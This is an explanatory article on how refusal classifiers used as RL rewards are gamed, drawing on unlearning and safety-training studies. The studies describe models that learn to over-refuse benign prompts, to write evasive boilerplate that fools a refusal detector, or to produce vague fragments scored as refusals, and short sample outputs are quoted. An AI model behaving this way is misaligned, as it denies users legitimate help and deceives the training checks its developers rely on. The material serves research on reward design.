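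In a group of eight with five plain refusals, two useful answers and one evasive reply, the refusals get an advantage of −0.77, the useful answers +1.22 and the evasive reply +1.42. Training mostly discourages refusing and encourages useful and evasive replies almost equally. Later, when refusals have disappeared, a group might contain seven useful answers and one evasive reply. The evasive reply then gets about +2.6, and the useful answers get −0.38. The classifier scores each type of reply as it did before, but training has started to discourage useful answers. A check early in the run could find steady improvement and miss this later change.

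### Score differences of a thousandth

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences most when a single response stands out from its group. Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers, and the classifier scores seven of them 0.990 and the eighth 0.991. The eighth answer is 0.000875 above the group's mean, and the standard deviation is about 0.00033. Its advantage is therefore about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1 and the rest 0. Adding the usual ε of 0.0001 to the standard deviation reduces the advantage only to 2.0.

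Rounding to two decimals removes this difference but can widen others. Scores of 0.994 and 0.996 become 0.99 and 1.00, and GRPO then trains on the difference as if it were real. Rounding also doesn't help with the evasive replies in the earlier example, which keep their lead of 0.09.

Rounding also helps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every response has the same reward. Raw classifier scores rarely match to the last decimal, so without rounding this filter would almost never remove a group. Balbastre and colleagues used a similar check to stop runs that weren't learning. They ended any run in which at most 5 per cent of groups had varying rewards during the first pass through the data.

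Another option is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of the standard deviation as the main difference between the three methods. The case for skipping the division is strongest when scores are noisy and close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so a standard deviation ten times smaller makes that minimum error a hundred times larger.

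*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested leaving out the division. With a learned reward model, which gives noisy scores on a continuous scale, this raised the trained model's win rate on a chatbot benchmark from 57.0 to 61.2 per cent, but it had little effect on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. A refusal classifier's raw probability is more like the learned reward, so the change would probably help there too. In the group of seven useful answers and one evasive reply, the evasive reply's advantage would fall from about 2.6 to 0.08, which is still positive, but the KL penalty would be much more likely to counteract it.

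### Behaviour that the policy never samples

The formula for the best policy multiplies starting probabilities, so a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the policy is limited by which responses are sampled during the run. Balbastre and colleagues used each batch of 64 responses for two update steps, so a run of 150 steps sampled at most 4,800 responses. A behaviour that stayed at 1 per cent of responses would appear about 48 times in that sample, while one that stayed at one in a million would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing at all.

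This limit can block the behaviour developers want. Balbastre and colleagues found that the original models nearly always gave facts about the person they were meant to forget. With an LLM-judge reward, training got under way for five of the ten people with the smallest model, two with the next size up, one with the size after that, and none with the largest. In trial runs with a simpler reward, sampling 16 or 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 didn't solve the problem for the two larger models.

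They then fine-tuned each model on examples of the desired answers until more than 10 per cent of its sampled responses earned full reward. After that, reinforcement learning with the judge worked consistently at all four model sizes.

The same limit can keep a policy from finding a classifier's weak points. Wang and colleagues suspect that this explains why their policy never exploited the planted bonus in two cases. Blessings are rare in ordinary instruction-following, and the required format was rare in health advice. They add that the policy might have found both in a longer run.

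A classifier's weak point may therefore be harmless with one policy but not with another. Fine-tuning can make the difference. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on examples, 1.2 per cent of which contained a trick for fooling the checker. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began using such tricks within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models also learned to cheat without that fine-tuning, but their real performance levelled off.

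Starting shares also matter a lot in the refusal example. If evasive replies had made up 0.01 per cent of responses at the start instead of 1 per cent, the best policy at β = 0.02 would give them about 2 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent.

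## An experiment in which refusal scores were gamed in both directions

Balbastre and colleagues used the garak refusal detector both to discourage refusals and to encourage them. Some of the models trained not to refuse wrote evasive text that the detector did not flag, and some of those trained to refuse wrote text that it wrongly flagged as refusals. It is less clear how often this happened, because the researchers' final audit used a broader definition of refusal than the detector did.

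### What the models had to forget

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model without damaging its other abilities. Developers may want to do this when the data is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Retraining a large model without the data usually costs too much. Ideally, the altered model would behave as if it had never seen the data. Most tests only check whether the model still reveals the information. A model that passes may still contain it, and may reveal it when someone rephrases the question or samples many replies.

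The experiment used RWKU, a benchmark of questions about 200 famous people. Balbastre and colleagues chose ten of these people, including Confucius, Karl Marx, Bruce Lee, Marlon Brando and Serena Williams. They trained a separate copy of the model to forget each person, using Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters.

The trained model was supposed to give a useful response without revealing the answer or refusing. For example, if a user asked which martial art Bruce Lee created, it should	describe martial arts in general.

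### The four rewards

The rewards use three quantities. F is 1 if a response contains none of the forbidden terms for that person and 0 otherwise. P is the detector's refusal probability, and N is 1 − P.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| R0 | F |
| R1 | 0.4F + 0.6NF |
| R2 | 0 if the detector flags a refusal, otherwise a judge's score from 0 to 1 |
| R4 | P |

The list of forbidden terms came from PURGE, an earlier method based on GRPO, described in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026). R0 uses only this list, R1 adds pressure against refusing, and R4 rewards only refusing. There is no R3. Balbastre and colleagues included R4 as a contrast, not as a way to get useful answers.

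For R2, GPT-5.4-nano scores every response that the detector lets through. A response scores 0 if it helps answer the question about the person, even without naming them, and 0.1 if it is still organised around that person. Boilerplate, vague redirection and gibberish score 0, or 0.2 if they contain something useful. A response without these faults scores 0.4 if it isn't useful, 0.6 if it is useful but off the topic, and 1 if it is useful and on the wider topic.

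The next table shows the rewards for five possible replies to the Bruce Lee question, in the simplified case where the detector's probability is always 0 or 1.

| Reply | Detector's label | R0 | R1 | R2 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Lee and his martial art | Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't answer that." | Refusal | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Useful paragraph on martial arts | Answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
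| Boilerplate about AI policy | Answer (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague four-word fragment | Refusal (wrong) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

R1 has no term for usefulness, so it relies on the detector to separate a useful paragraph from boilerplate. If the detector passes both, they earn the same reward. R4 doesn't distinguish a real refusal from a fragment that the detector wrongly flags. R2 requires a response to satisfy both the detector and the judge, so neither the boilerplate nor the fragment earns a reward in these examples.

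### Cold and warm starts

In a cold start, reinforcement learning begins with the original model. In a warm start, researchers first fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. Here the examples were generated answers of four to six sentences that moved to a neighbouring subject, left out the person's name and works, and didn't refuse. All the warm-started models were fine-tuned on these answers, including those then trained with R4 to refuse.

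The warm start was light, particularly for the larger models. It only had to make the wanted answers common enough to be sampled. Before reinforcement learning, the warm-started 7B model's most likely replies still gave away information about the person 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the 0.5B model.

Without that help, only one 3B run, which used R2, started to learn, and no 7B run did. The 0.5B and 1.5B models trained from a cold start for all ten people with R0, R1 and R4, but they mostly learned the wrong thing.

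### Training against refusal

Balbastre and colleagues audited each trained model on 60 prompts kept out of training, taking its most likely reply to each. GPT-5.6-luna, which played no part in the rewards, then answered six separate yes/no questions about each reply. Its refusal label covers plain refusals, claims of ignorance, avoiding the topic, and generic talk about AI policy. The table gives three of the six results for models trained with R1, as medians over the ten people.

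| Model and start | Refusal or avoidance | Useful on the wider topic | Reveals information about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, cold | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5B, warm | 20.0% | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| 1.5B, cold | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5B, warm | 37.5% | 97.5% | 30.8% |
| 3B, warm | 32.5% | 95.0% | 45.0% |
| 7B, warm | 45.8% | 97.5% | 36.7% |

When training began from a cold start, a reward meant to discourage refusing typically produced models that only refused or avoided the question, although the original models had almost never done either.

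One published example comes from a cold-started 1.5B model that was supposed to forget Karl Marx. When asked how the Industrial Revolution had influenced his thinking, the model apologised, described itself as an AI bound by its creators' rules, and cited an edict on internet security. It said that discussing particular people or political history might be controversial, and offered to help with something else. The detector classified this reply as a non-refusal, and Balbastre and colleagues call it classifier hacking.

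The result was more consistent at 1.5B than at 0.5B. The published quartiles imply that the 1.5B model refused or avoided every audited prompt for at least eight of the ten people. The 0.5B model did so for at least six, but for at least three others it refused or avoided no more than 25 per cent of the prompts. Some of the 0.5B models still gave away information in most of their replies.

The warm-started models did much better, but training against refusal lowered the refusal rate measured by the audit only for the 0.5B model, from 40 per cent after the warm-up to 20 per cent after R1. The rate rose from 10 to 37.5 per cent at 1.5B, from 8.3 to 32.5 per cent at 3B, and from 0 to 45.8 per cent at 7B.

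### Did the detector cause the collapse?

R0 doesn't use the detector, yet from a cold start it also gave a median of 100 per cent refusal or avoidance at both 0.5B and 1.5B. The 100 per cent figures therefore don't show that the cold-started models fooled the detector. Models that almost always name the person can earn their first reward under R0 by saying nothing about them.

R1 could produce the same result even with a perfect detector. Suppose a cold-started model writes eight replies to a prompt. Six name the person and score 0, one is a plain refusal and one is boilerplate. If the detector counts the last two as refusals, each scores 0.4 and gets an advantage of about +1.7. Training makes both more common because no other reply in the group scores higher. Once every reply is a refusal scoring 0.4, the advantages fall to zero and the model keeps refusing.

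If the detector passes the boilerplate instead, the boilerplate scores 1 and its advantage rises to about +2.4, while the plain refusal's advantage falls to +0.7. Training then pushes the model towards boilerplate in particular, and continues to do so after the model has stopped naming the person.

Response lengths suggest that something like this happened. In the 0.5B and 1.5B runs with R1, responses became short early in training and then grew longer again. Balbastre and colleagues think the forbidden-term list first favoured brief avoidance, and the penalty on refusal then pushed the models towards longer text. Training would have done little to lengthen the responses of a model stuck on plain refusals.

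The final rewards provide a more direct check. If none of a model's responses contains a forbidden term, its average reward is 0.4 plus 0.6 times the average N. A model that only writes refusals the detector recognises would average about 0.4. An average of 0.94 would mean the detector's average non-refusal probability was 0.9. If the audit labelled nearly all of those responses as refusals or avoidance, its labels would clearly contradict the detector's scores.

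The detector did help after a warm start, at least in the three smaller models. The median rate of refusal or avoidance fell from 98.3 per cent with R0 to 20 per cent with R1 at 0.5B, from 99.2 to 37.5 per cent at 1.5B, and from 73.3 to 32.5 per cent at 3B. At 7B the rate was higher with R1 (45.8 against 18.3 per cent), though the results varied so much between people that the two ranges largely overlap. Without a warm start, when the model couldn't yet write good answers, the same detector failed to prevent a collapse.

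### Training towards refusal

R4 mostly worked as intended. The median rate of refusal or avoidance was 100 per cent for every 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B model that trained, and about 95 per cent for the warm-started 7B model.

But some of the 7B models learned to produce text that scored as a refusal without being one. One model was supposed to forget Marlon Brando. When asked how his acting technique had influenced film, with examples of his performances, it replied only with a four-word remark that the method was transformative. The reply doesn't decline the request or claim ignorance, and is if anything a very poor attempt at an answer.

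The warm-up may have contributed to this. After it, the typical 7B model refused none of the audit prompts, so reinforcement learning had few real refusals to strengthen. It could still strengthen any reply the detector scored slightly higher than the others, and a short, vague fragment gives a classifier little evidence that the model answered. Balbastre and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could by repeating the 7B runs after a warm-up on plain refusals.

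The audit can't show how common these fragments were, because a judge could reasonably label the Brando reply as avoiding the topic, and fragments like it would then be among the 95 per cent that count as refusal or avoidance. A model that had learned to write only fragments might look the same in the audit as one that had learned to refuse properly.

### The reward that filtered refusals first

R2 gave the best results, though it trained reliably only after a warm start. Here it is beside the other two rewards that use the detector, for the warm-started 3B model:

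| Reward | Refusal or avoidance | Useful on the wider topic | Reveals information about the person | Change in RWKU forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 32.5% | 95.0% | 45.0% | −0.217 |
| R2 | 82.5% | 98.3% | 1.7% | −0.218 |
| R4 | 100% | 6.7% | 0% | −0.261 |

The RWKU forget score measures how well a model still answers the benchmark's questions about the person, so a larger fall should mean better forgetting. R1 and R2 look equally good on this score, but models trained with R1 revealed something about the person in nearly half of their audited replies. R4 looks best, but its models had become almost useless on the wider topic. At 7B, R4 barely changed the forget score (−0.036), although only 6.7 per cent of the audited replies revealed information.

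This matters for other unlearning research, which often relies on such scores. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) compared graded penalties for forbidden terms with PURGE's all-or-nothing penalty on RWKU. After 100 steps, the best graded reward had improved forgetting by 25.2 per cent and PURGE's by 13.3 per cent. Those figures show faster forgetting, but they can't show whether the models learned to discuss the wider topic or to avoid it.

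However, R2 often failed to train the model from a cold start. In the two 1.5B runs that did train, a median of 97.5 per cent of audited replies were useful on the wider topic and only 3.3 per cent revealed information about the person. But in the only 3B run that trained from a cold start, 98.3 per cent of audited replies still revealed such information. R2 also took the most computing time, at 32 of the experiment's 89 GPU-hours, compared with 14 for R4.

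The audit may also slightly overstate how well R2 worked. The questions in R2's rubric resemble those in the audit, so R2 trained the models on something close to the final test, though with a different judge. A full score also didn't guarantee a good answer. One reply from a 7B model earned the maximum by avoiding Bruce Lee and discussing martial arts films, but the reply was generic, listed *The Last Samurai* as a karate film, and broke off mid-sentence.

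### Classifier error or a different definition?

The R2 results also show how broad the audit's refusal label is. At 3B, the audit labelled 82.5 per cent of replies as refusal or avoidance and 98.3 per cent as useful on the wider topic, so most replies must have had both labels. That is reasonable because these models were trained to change the subject, but it means that a high refusal rate in the audit isn't necessarily a failure. For the cold-started R1 models, the better evidence of failure is that almost none of their replies were useful on the wider topic.

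When the detector and the audit disagree, either the detector is wrong or the two are measuring different things. If a model changes the subject without declining anything, a refusal detector should pass the response, and an audit that counts avoidance should flag it. The mistake would be using a refusal detector as a reward to prevent avoidance in general, and a more accurate detector wouldn't fix it.

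The two published examples look more like classifier errors. The Marx reply apologises and explains why the model should not discuss the subject, which most people would call a refusal even under a fairly narrow definition. The Brando reply isn't a refusal under any usual definition. But Balbastre and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, and they didn't measure how often either kind of reply occurred.

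They could separate the two explanations by having people read a random sample of responses from each trained model, without knowing the reward or the detector's score. The readers would record whether each response plainly refuses, claims ignorance, changes the subject or answers. Plain refusals that the detector passed and answers that it flagged would be classifier errors. Responses that change the subject would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definition.

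Labelling samples from several points in each run would also show whether training caused the errors. If the detector missed 5 per cent of plain refusals at the start and 80 per cent at the end, the policy must have moved towards the kinds of refusal that the detector misses. A steady 5 per cent would suggest that the policy never learned to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Balbastre and colleagues ran each combination of person, model size, start and reward with only one random seed, so the quartiles show how results vary between people, not how much they would vary if someone repeated the same run. Chance is unlikely to explain the large difference between cold and warm starts, which appears in most of the ten people at 1.5B. But it could easily explain whether a particular model learned to produce boilerplate or fragments.

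### RULE and its refusal patterns

Other researchers have made refusal the goal of unlearning. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions about a chosen person while still answering similar questions about other people. They detected refusals with a long regular expression that matched phrases such as "not sure", "no idea" and "beyond my knowledge".

For a question about the person the model should forget, such as Stephen King, a response gets a reward of 0.5 for matching a refusal pattern and another 0.5 for mentioning the person's name. For a similar question about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling, it gets 0.5 for not matching a refusal pattern and another 0.5 if its wording is close enough to the original model's answer.

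RULE also depends on a warm start, but its warm start teaches refusals. The table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method. Both scores measure overlap with the correct answers, so a good method scores low for the forgotten person and high for other people.

| Version | Forgotten person | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Full RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 |
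| No warm start | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| No similar questions about other people | 19.9 | 23.6 |

The model learned very little without the warm start because it rarely produced a refusal that could be rewarded. Without the similar questions, it stopped properly answering questions about other people as well.

Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, reused RULE's patterns for models that also read images. They produced the first refusals differently, by changing one of the model's internal layers so that it processed the material to be forgotten more like something unfamiliar. Even at the strongest setting they report for a 4-billion-parameter model, only about 5 per cent of sampled responses were refusals when reinforcement learning began. That was still enough for training, because about a third of groups of eight responses would contain both a refusal and an answer.

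### How far to trust the 95 per cent figure

Zhang and colleagues report that their patterns agreed with human labels in over 95 per cent of cases sampled from training. This check is more relevant than a score on a public test set because the responses came from the policy itself. The high agreement also suggests that simple patterns can work well when a warm start has taught the model to refuse in a few standard ways.

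But the paper gives no sample size. If people had checked 100 responses and agreed with the patterns on 96, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 98 per cent. The paper also doesn't report false positives and false negatives separately. If most of the sampled responses were refusals, patterns that matched almost every response could also reach 95 per cent agreement.

Training on RWKU lasted only 20 steps, so the policy had little time to find weaknesses. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted errors, exploitation began no earlier than step 68. *RULE*'s runs lasted 187 steps on another benchmark, which involved forgetting the Harry Potter books, but the 95 per cent figure isn't broken down by benchmark.

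The published patterns have weaknesses in both directions. They include "can't provide" but not "cannot provide", so they appear to miss "I cannot provide an answer to that", which the paper lists as a successful match. They would also match the hypothetical reply "Stephen King had no idea that *Carrie*, his first published novel, would sell so well." If the question was about the title of his first novel, this reply answers it but still earns the full reward of 1 because it contains "no idea" and his name.

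There is no evidence that RULE's models learned to write such replies, and the large fall in their scores for the forgotten person suggests that they mostly didn't. Guang and colleagues reduced the risk by first checking for the correct answer and giving 0 to any response that includes it, whatever else the response contains. This would catch the *Carrie* reply if the check can find a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

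Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay What Matters*, later reran RULE on the Harry Potter benchmark. An automated judge rated the helpfulness of its refusals at 38.2 out of 100, compared with 81.4 in the original paper. They then changed the training to reuse low-scoring responses. This raised the model's score from 46.3 to 56.2 on material it was supposed to keep, but helpfulness fell further, to 28.7. On RWKU, the same change lowered helpfulness from 71.9 to 56.3. The reward checks only for refusal wording and a name, so it doesn't prevent refusals from becoming less helpful, but these drops don't prove reward gaming.

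Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, rewarded single tokens instead of whole responses. When a question concerns something the model should forget, tokens typical of refusals get +1 and tokens that give away the answer get −1. For other questions the signs are reversed. If a model apologises and then reveals the answer, the answer tokens are still penalised, whereas the apology might mislead a classifier that scores the whole response. The method improved forgetting by up to 30.5 per cent over the best earlier one. But this kind of reward favours refusal wording even when the response as a whole doesn't refuse, so a vague reply full of such wording could still score well.

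## Safety training that rewards refusal, and the pull towards refusing everything

When Zhang and colleagues removed questions about other people from RULE's training, the model stopped answering those questions properly. Safety training can spread refusals in the same way, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. If a reward depends only on whether the output is harmless, a refusal always earns it, while an answer earns it only if it contains nothing harmful. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* notes that a model that refuses everything is easily safe but has zero utility.

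### When refusing earns more than answering

Suppose a policy can't tell whether a prompt is risky and puts the chance at p. Refusing beats answering by R points on a risky prompt, and answering beats refusing by B points on a benign one. Refusing then earns more on average if

pR > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (R + B)

When only harmlessness is rewarded, refusing a benign prompt carries no penalty, so B and the threshold are both 0. The policy can never do better than refusing, and answering is worse if the answer has any chance of being unsafe.

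GRPO adds to the problem. If a group of eight responses to a harmful prompt contains three refusals and five unsafe answers, the refusals get an advantage of +1.29 and the unsafe answers get −0.77. On a benign prompt, all eight responses are probably harmless, so every advantage is zero. If the refusals learned on harmful prompts start to appear on benign ones, the reward does not discourage them.

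### Rewarding safety alone

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests this kind of reward on Qwen3-4B, a small language model that can either answer directly or write out its thinking first. The "guard-only" reward was 1 if the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard labelled both the thinking and the final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. The guard's middle label, "controversial", also earned 0.

All the training prompts were harmful. The researchers sampled eight responses to each one and discarded the prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. Even if the researchers had included ordinary prompts, this filter would have removed most of them.

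They also tried the "hybrid" reward described earlier. It uses a helpfulness score from another model, WorldPM, but caps that score at −10 if the guard labels the thinking or the answer unsafe, and at −5 if the guard labels the answer a refusal.

The table gives the results in per cent. Arena-Hard is a general chatbot benchmark, on which GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

| Mode and reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals, by WildGuard | Arena-Hard win rate |
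|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Direct, guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Direct, hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Thinking, before training | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

None of these figures comes from the guard used in training. The researchers kept it out of the final safety evaluation in case the policy had learned to game it. They used its scores only to plot safety and refusal rates during training. Qwen3-235B is not fully independent of the guard, though, because a version of it helped label the guard's training data.

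The guard-only model didn't refuse everything. Its score on a mathematics competition rose slightly in both modes, and its Arena-Hard win rate fell by only one or two points, whereas a model that refused every prompt would have scored zero on both. The refusals seem to have spread mainly to prompts like those in training.

The number of benign requests the model refused is less clear, because the test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, and the technical report doesn't give separate refusal rates for them. If 96.6 per cent is the rate for all 2,210 prompts, the model refused about 2,135, including at least 135 benign ones. If it is the rate for the harmful prompts alone, a developer would want most of those refusals. It is unlikely to be the rate for the benign prompts alone, because the hybrid model's refusal rate of 5.3 per cent doesn't match any whole number of refusals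 out of 210.

### What the hybrid reward encourages

The hybrid reward penalises refusal on every prompt, including harmful ones, so the low refusal rates probably mean that the hybrid model rarely declines harmful requests outright and instead writes responses that WildGuard classifies as harmless. This could be an improvement, since someone who asks for a forged sick note might get advice on how to talk to an employer about time off.

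But the reward doesn't require the reply to be that useful. An evasive non-answer with a helpfulness score of −3 still scores higher than a clear refusal, which can't score above −5. The researchers used outside judges to check safety, refusal and general ability, but don't report how useful the replies to harmful prompts were. The higher Arena-Hard win rates show that the model still answers ordinary questions well.

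Refusing can still earn the policy a higher expected score when the guard might flag an answer. Suppose an answer scores 2 if the guard accepts it and −10 if the guard flags it as unsafe, while a refusal scores −5. Refusing then has the higher expected score once the chance of a flag exceeds 7 in 12, or about 58 per cent. A harmless reply that isn't a refusal avoids both penalties.

The measured effect of this training depends on which safety judge is used. In direct mode, the share of responses that WildGuard classified as unsafe fell by 95 per cent, from 35.3 to 1.9 per cent. The share that Qwen3-235B classified as unsafe fell by 74 per cent, from 52.5 to 13.5 per cent. The two judges' results are nearly the same for the guard-only model, probably because plain refusals are easy to judge.

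The treatment of controversial responses may explain part of the difference. The guard-only reward excluded them, but the hybrid formula mentions only unsafe ones. If controversial responses kept their helpfulness scores, training could have rewarded the policy for writing them, and a stricter judge might classify many of them as unsafe.

The hybrid reward also somewhat reduced the model's performance outside safety. In thinking mode, its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9 to 51.2 per cent, and its mathematics score fell from 65.6 to 63.5.

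### A threshold of one in three

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* studies a reward that penalises refusing benign prompts too lightly. The policies were Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images and had 2 to 32 billion parameters. The first reward, R1, set out earlier, has a refusal threshold of one in three (R is 6.0 and B is 3.0). If a policy estimates a 40 per cent chance of risk, refusing earns 0.4 × 3.0 − 0.6 × 1.5 = +0.3 on average, and answering earns −0.3.

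The mix of training prompts made refusing everything a competitive strategy. Of the 649 prompts in the main set, 234 (36 per cent) were risky, so a policy that ignored both the image and the question would earn slightly more by refusing everything than by answering everything. (The paper also describes the set as 70 per cent benign and 30 per cent risky, which would make answering everything slightly better.) A second training set added 260 ambiguous prompts, on which refusing earns 1.5 points more than answering. This raised the average advantage of refusing everything from 0.24 to 0.73 points per prompt.

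R1 also deducts 0.01 points per word, which favours refusals because they are short. A 150-word answer loses 1.42 points more than an eight-word refusal. That reduces B from 3.0 to 1.58 and raises R from 6.0 to 7.42, so the threshold drops from 33 to 18 per cent. The policy could reduce this penalty by writing shorter answers.

### What the policies did, and what better rewards changed

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on mostly benign examples with helpful answers, then trained it with GRPO. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the responses using the image, the risk label and a reference answer. It counted needless refusals and stock refusals, among other things, as reward hacking. The table shows the percentage of responses counted as reward hacking for policies trained without ambiguous prompts.

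| Model size | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

The 42.6 per cent understates the problem, because it is a share of all 320 test prompts and only 239 of them were benign. The judge doesn't count correct refusals of risky prompts as hacking. If every response it did count was a needless refusal, the smallest model refused 57 per cent of the benign prompts.

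Larger models did better, perhaps because they were less often unsure which prompts were risky. But R1 made even the largest model worse overall. The judge rated 54.9 per cent of its responses worse than the same model's responses before reinforcement learning. With ambiguous prompts, the 2B model's hacking rate rose to 48.1 per cent.

R2 changed the scores for refusing and answering, and added a bonus of up to 3 points for using the same words as the reference answer, which was a helpful reply for benign prompts and a short refusal for risky ones. The new refusal scores alone would put the threshold at 36 per cent, about the same as before. R2 also stopped rewarding refusals of ambiguous prompts, but the runs in the table included no ambiguous prompts. The word matching therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement.

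A policy could game word matching by listing likely words, because a response that contains a quarter of the reference answer's distinct words earns half the available points. R2 improved average quality at every model size, but 26.4 per cent of the 32B model's responses got worse.

R3 added points for mentioning objects in the image and deducted points for words that matched neither the image nor the reference answer. It produced more hacking than R2 at every size. A policy can name the objects in an image without using them to answer the question. On a separate task about charts, the researchers replaced this word check with a judge model, and hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They attribute the different outcomes to the reliability of the check, but the tasks also differed.

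They also argue that reinforcement learning created new failures. Among responses that earned more reward than the fine-tuned model's response to the same prompt, the hacking rate was often higher than the overall rate. But this measure doesn't account for whether the fine-tuned model had already failed on that prompt. The direct comparison of quality before and after reinforcement learning is better evidence.

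In a more extreme test, the reward was 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the prompt, and usually −1 for a response without refusal wording. The judge classed about half of the responses as hacking with GRPO and about two thirds with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. The researchers recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. However, GRPO was also the slowest of the methods to raise its reward, so the model may have hacked less only because it learned more slowly.

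R1, R2 and R3 all detect refusals with a list of eleven phrases, so a policy could open with "I'm sorry", answer a risky question in full, and still be counted as refusing. The judge that compared quality before and after training had instructions to mark down helpful answers to risky prompts, so it should have caught this, but the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

### Grading the style of a refusal

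*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case of blanket refusal at OpenAI. In a first run, using a reward model trained on human ratings, the policy refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. Only a third of the rated examples for harmless prompts included a bad refusal, so the reward model had seen three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers, so B was close to 0. Safety ratings made up only about 1 per cent of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding refusals as low-rated examples.

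They also developed an alternative, rule-based rewards, which OpenAI has used since the launch of GPT-4. A grader model reads each response and estimates the probability that certain statements about it are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities or a score calculated from them, and each w is a weight. Mu and colleagues chose the weights so that, in synthetic examples, better responses to a prompt outscored worse ones.

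The rules depend on the prompt. For a request for criminal advice, the best response is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, without a lecture. For someone considering self-harm, the best response is more sympathetic but still declines to give methods. For a harmless request, the rules rank a refusal below an answer, so refusing lowers the reward.

Researchers compared the trained models without knowing which was which:

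| Reward | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings, corrected | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based model avoided most of the needless refusals but was somewhat less safe, though how much less is not as clear. The evaluators judged that only 70 prompts called for a refusal and 283 for an answer. The published standard errors suggest that the safety figures cover about 330 responses, most of which must have been to harmless prompts. On that basis, the rule-based model gave about nine unsafe responses. If all nine were to harmful prompts, it responded unsafely to roughly one in eight harmful prompts.

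Under these rules, a policy could score well by refusing, in perfect wording, a mislabelled prompt that it should have answered. An automatic system assigned the training labels, and people disagreed with about 10 per cent of those that called for a plain refusal. A policy could also exploit the grader's errors. Even the largest grader was only 83 per cent accurate at telling whether a response fully complied, so an incomplete answer could sometimes earn credit as a complete one. The helpfulness score limits this but may not prevent it.

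The total reward was less accurate with smaller graders. With the smallest, it ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 33 per cent of comparisons for harmless prompts, but in 5 per cent for prompts that called for a plain refusal. With the largest, these rates were 1.5 and 0.3 per cent. Training with a small grader therefore rewards correct refusals more reliably than good answers, and policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless prompts.

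Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their main automated evaluation could share the reward's errors because both use the same grader statements, so they added the human comparison and several outside classifiers. On unsafe prompts from real users, the grader rated 96.0 per cent of the rule-based model's responses safe, while two outside classifiers rated 95.9 and 95.2 per cent safe. This agreement suggests that the model had not learned to exploit errors in the grader's safety judgments. They don't report a similar check for incomplete answers.

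### Averaging helpfulness with a refusal check

Kim and Kumar train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, with a different reward for each. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 minus the harmfulness score that OpenAI's Moderation API gives the answer. Any innocuous text therefore earns nearly the full reward, whether it is a thoughtful refusal or an unrelated remark about the weather. They include the harmless prompts to stop the policy from collapsing into refusals.

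On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a score from Skywork, a general reward model that favours helpful answers, and a score from GPT-5-mini, which classifies the response as a refusal or not. GPT-5-mini's instructions describe refusals as direct, with phrases such as "I'm not allowed to answer that question", so a vague non-answer could pass this check and be penalised only by Skywork. The influence of each score also depends on its scale. If not refusing adds one point before averaging and Skywork's scores differ by several points between responses, the refusal check has little influence.

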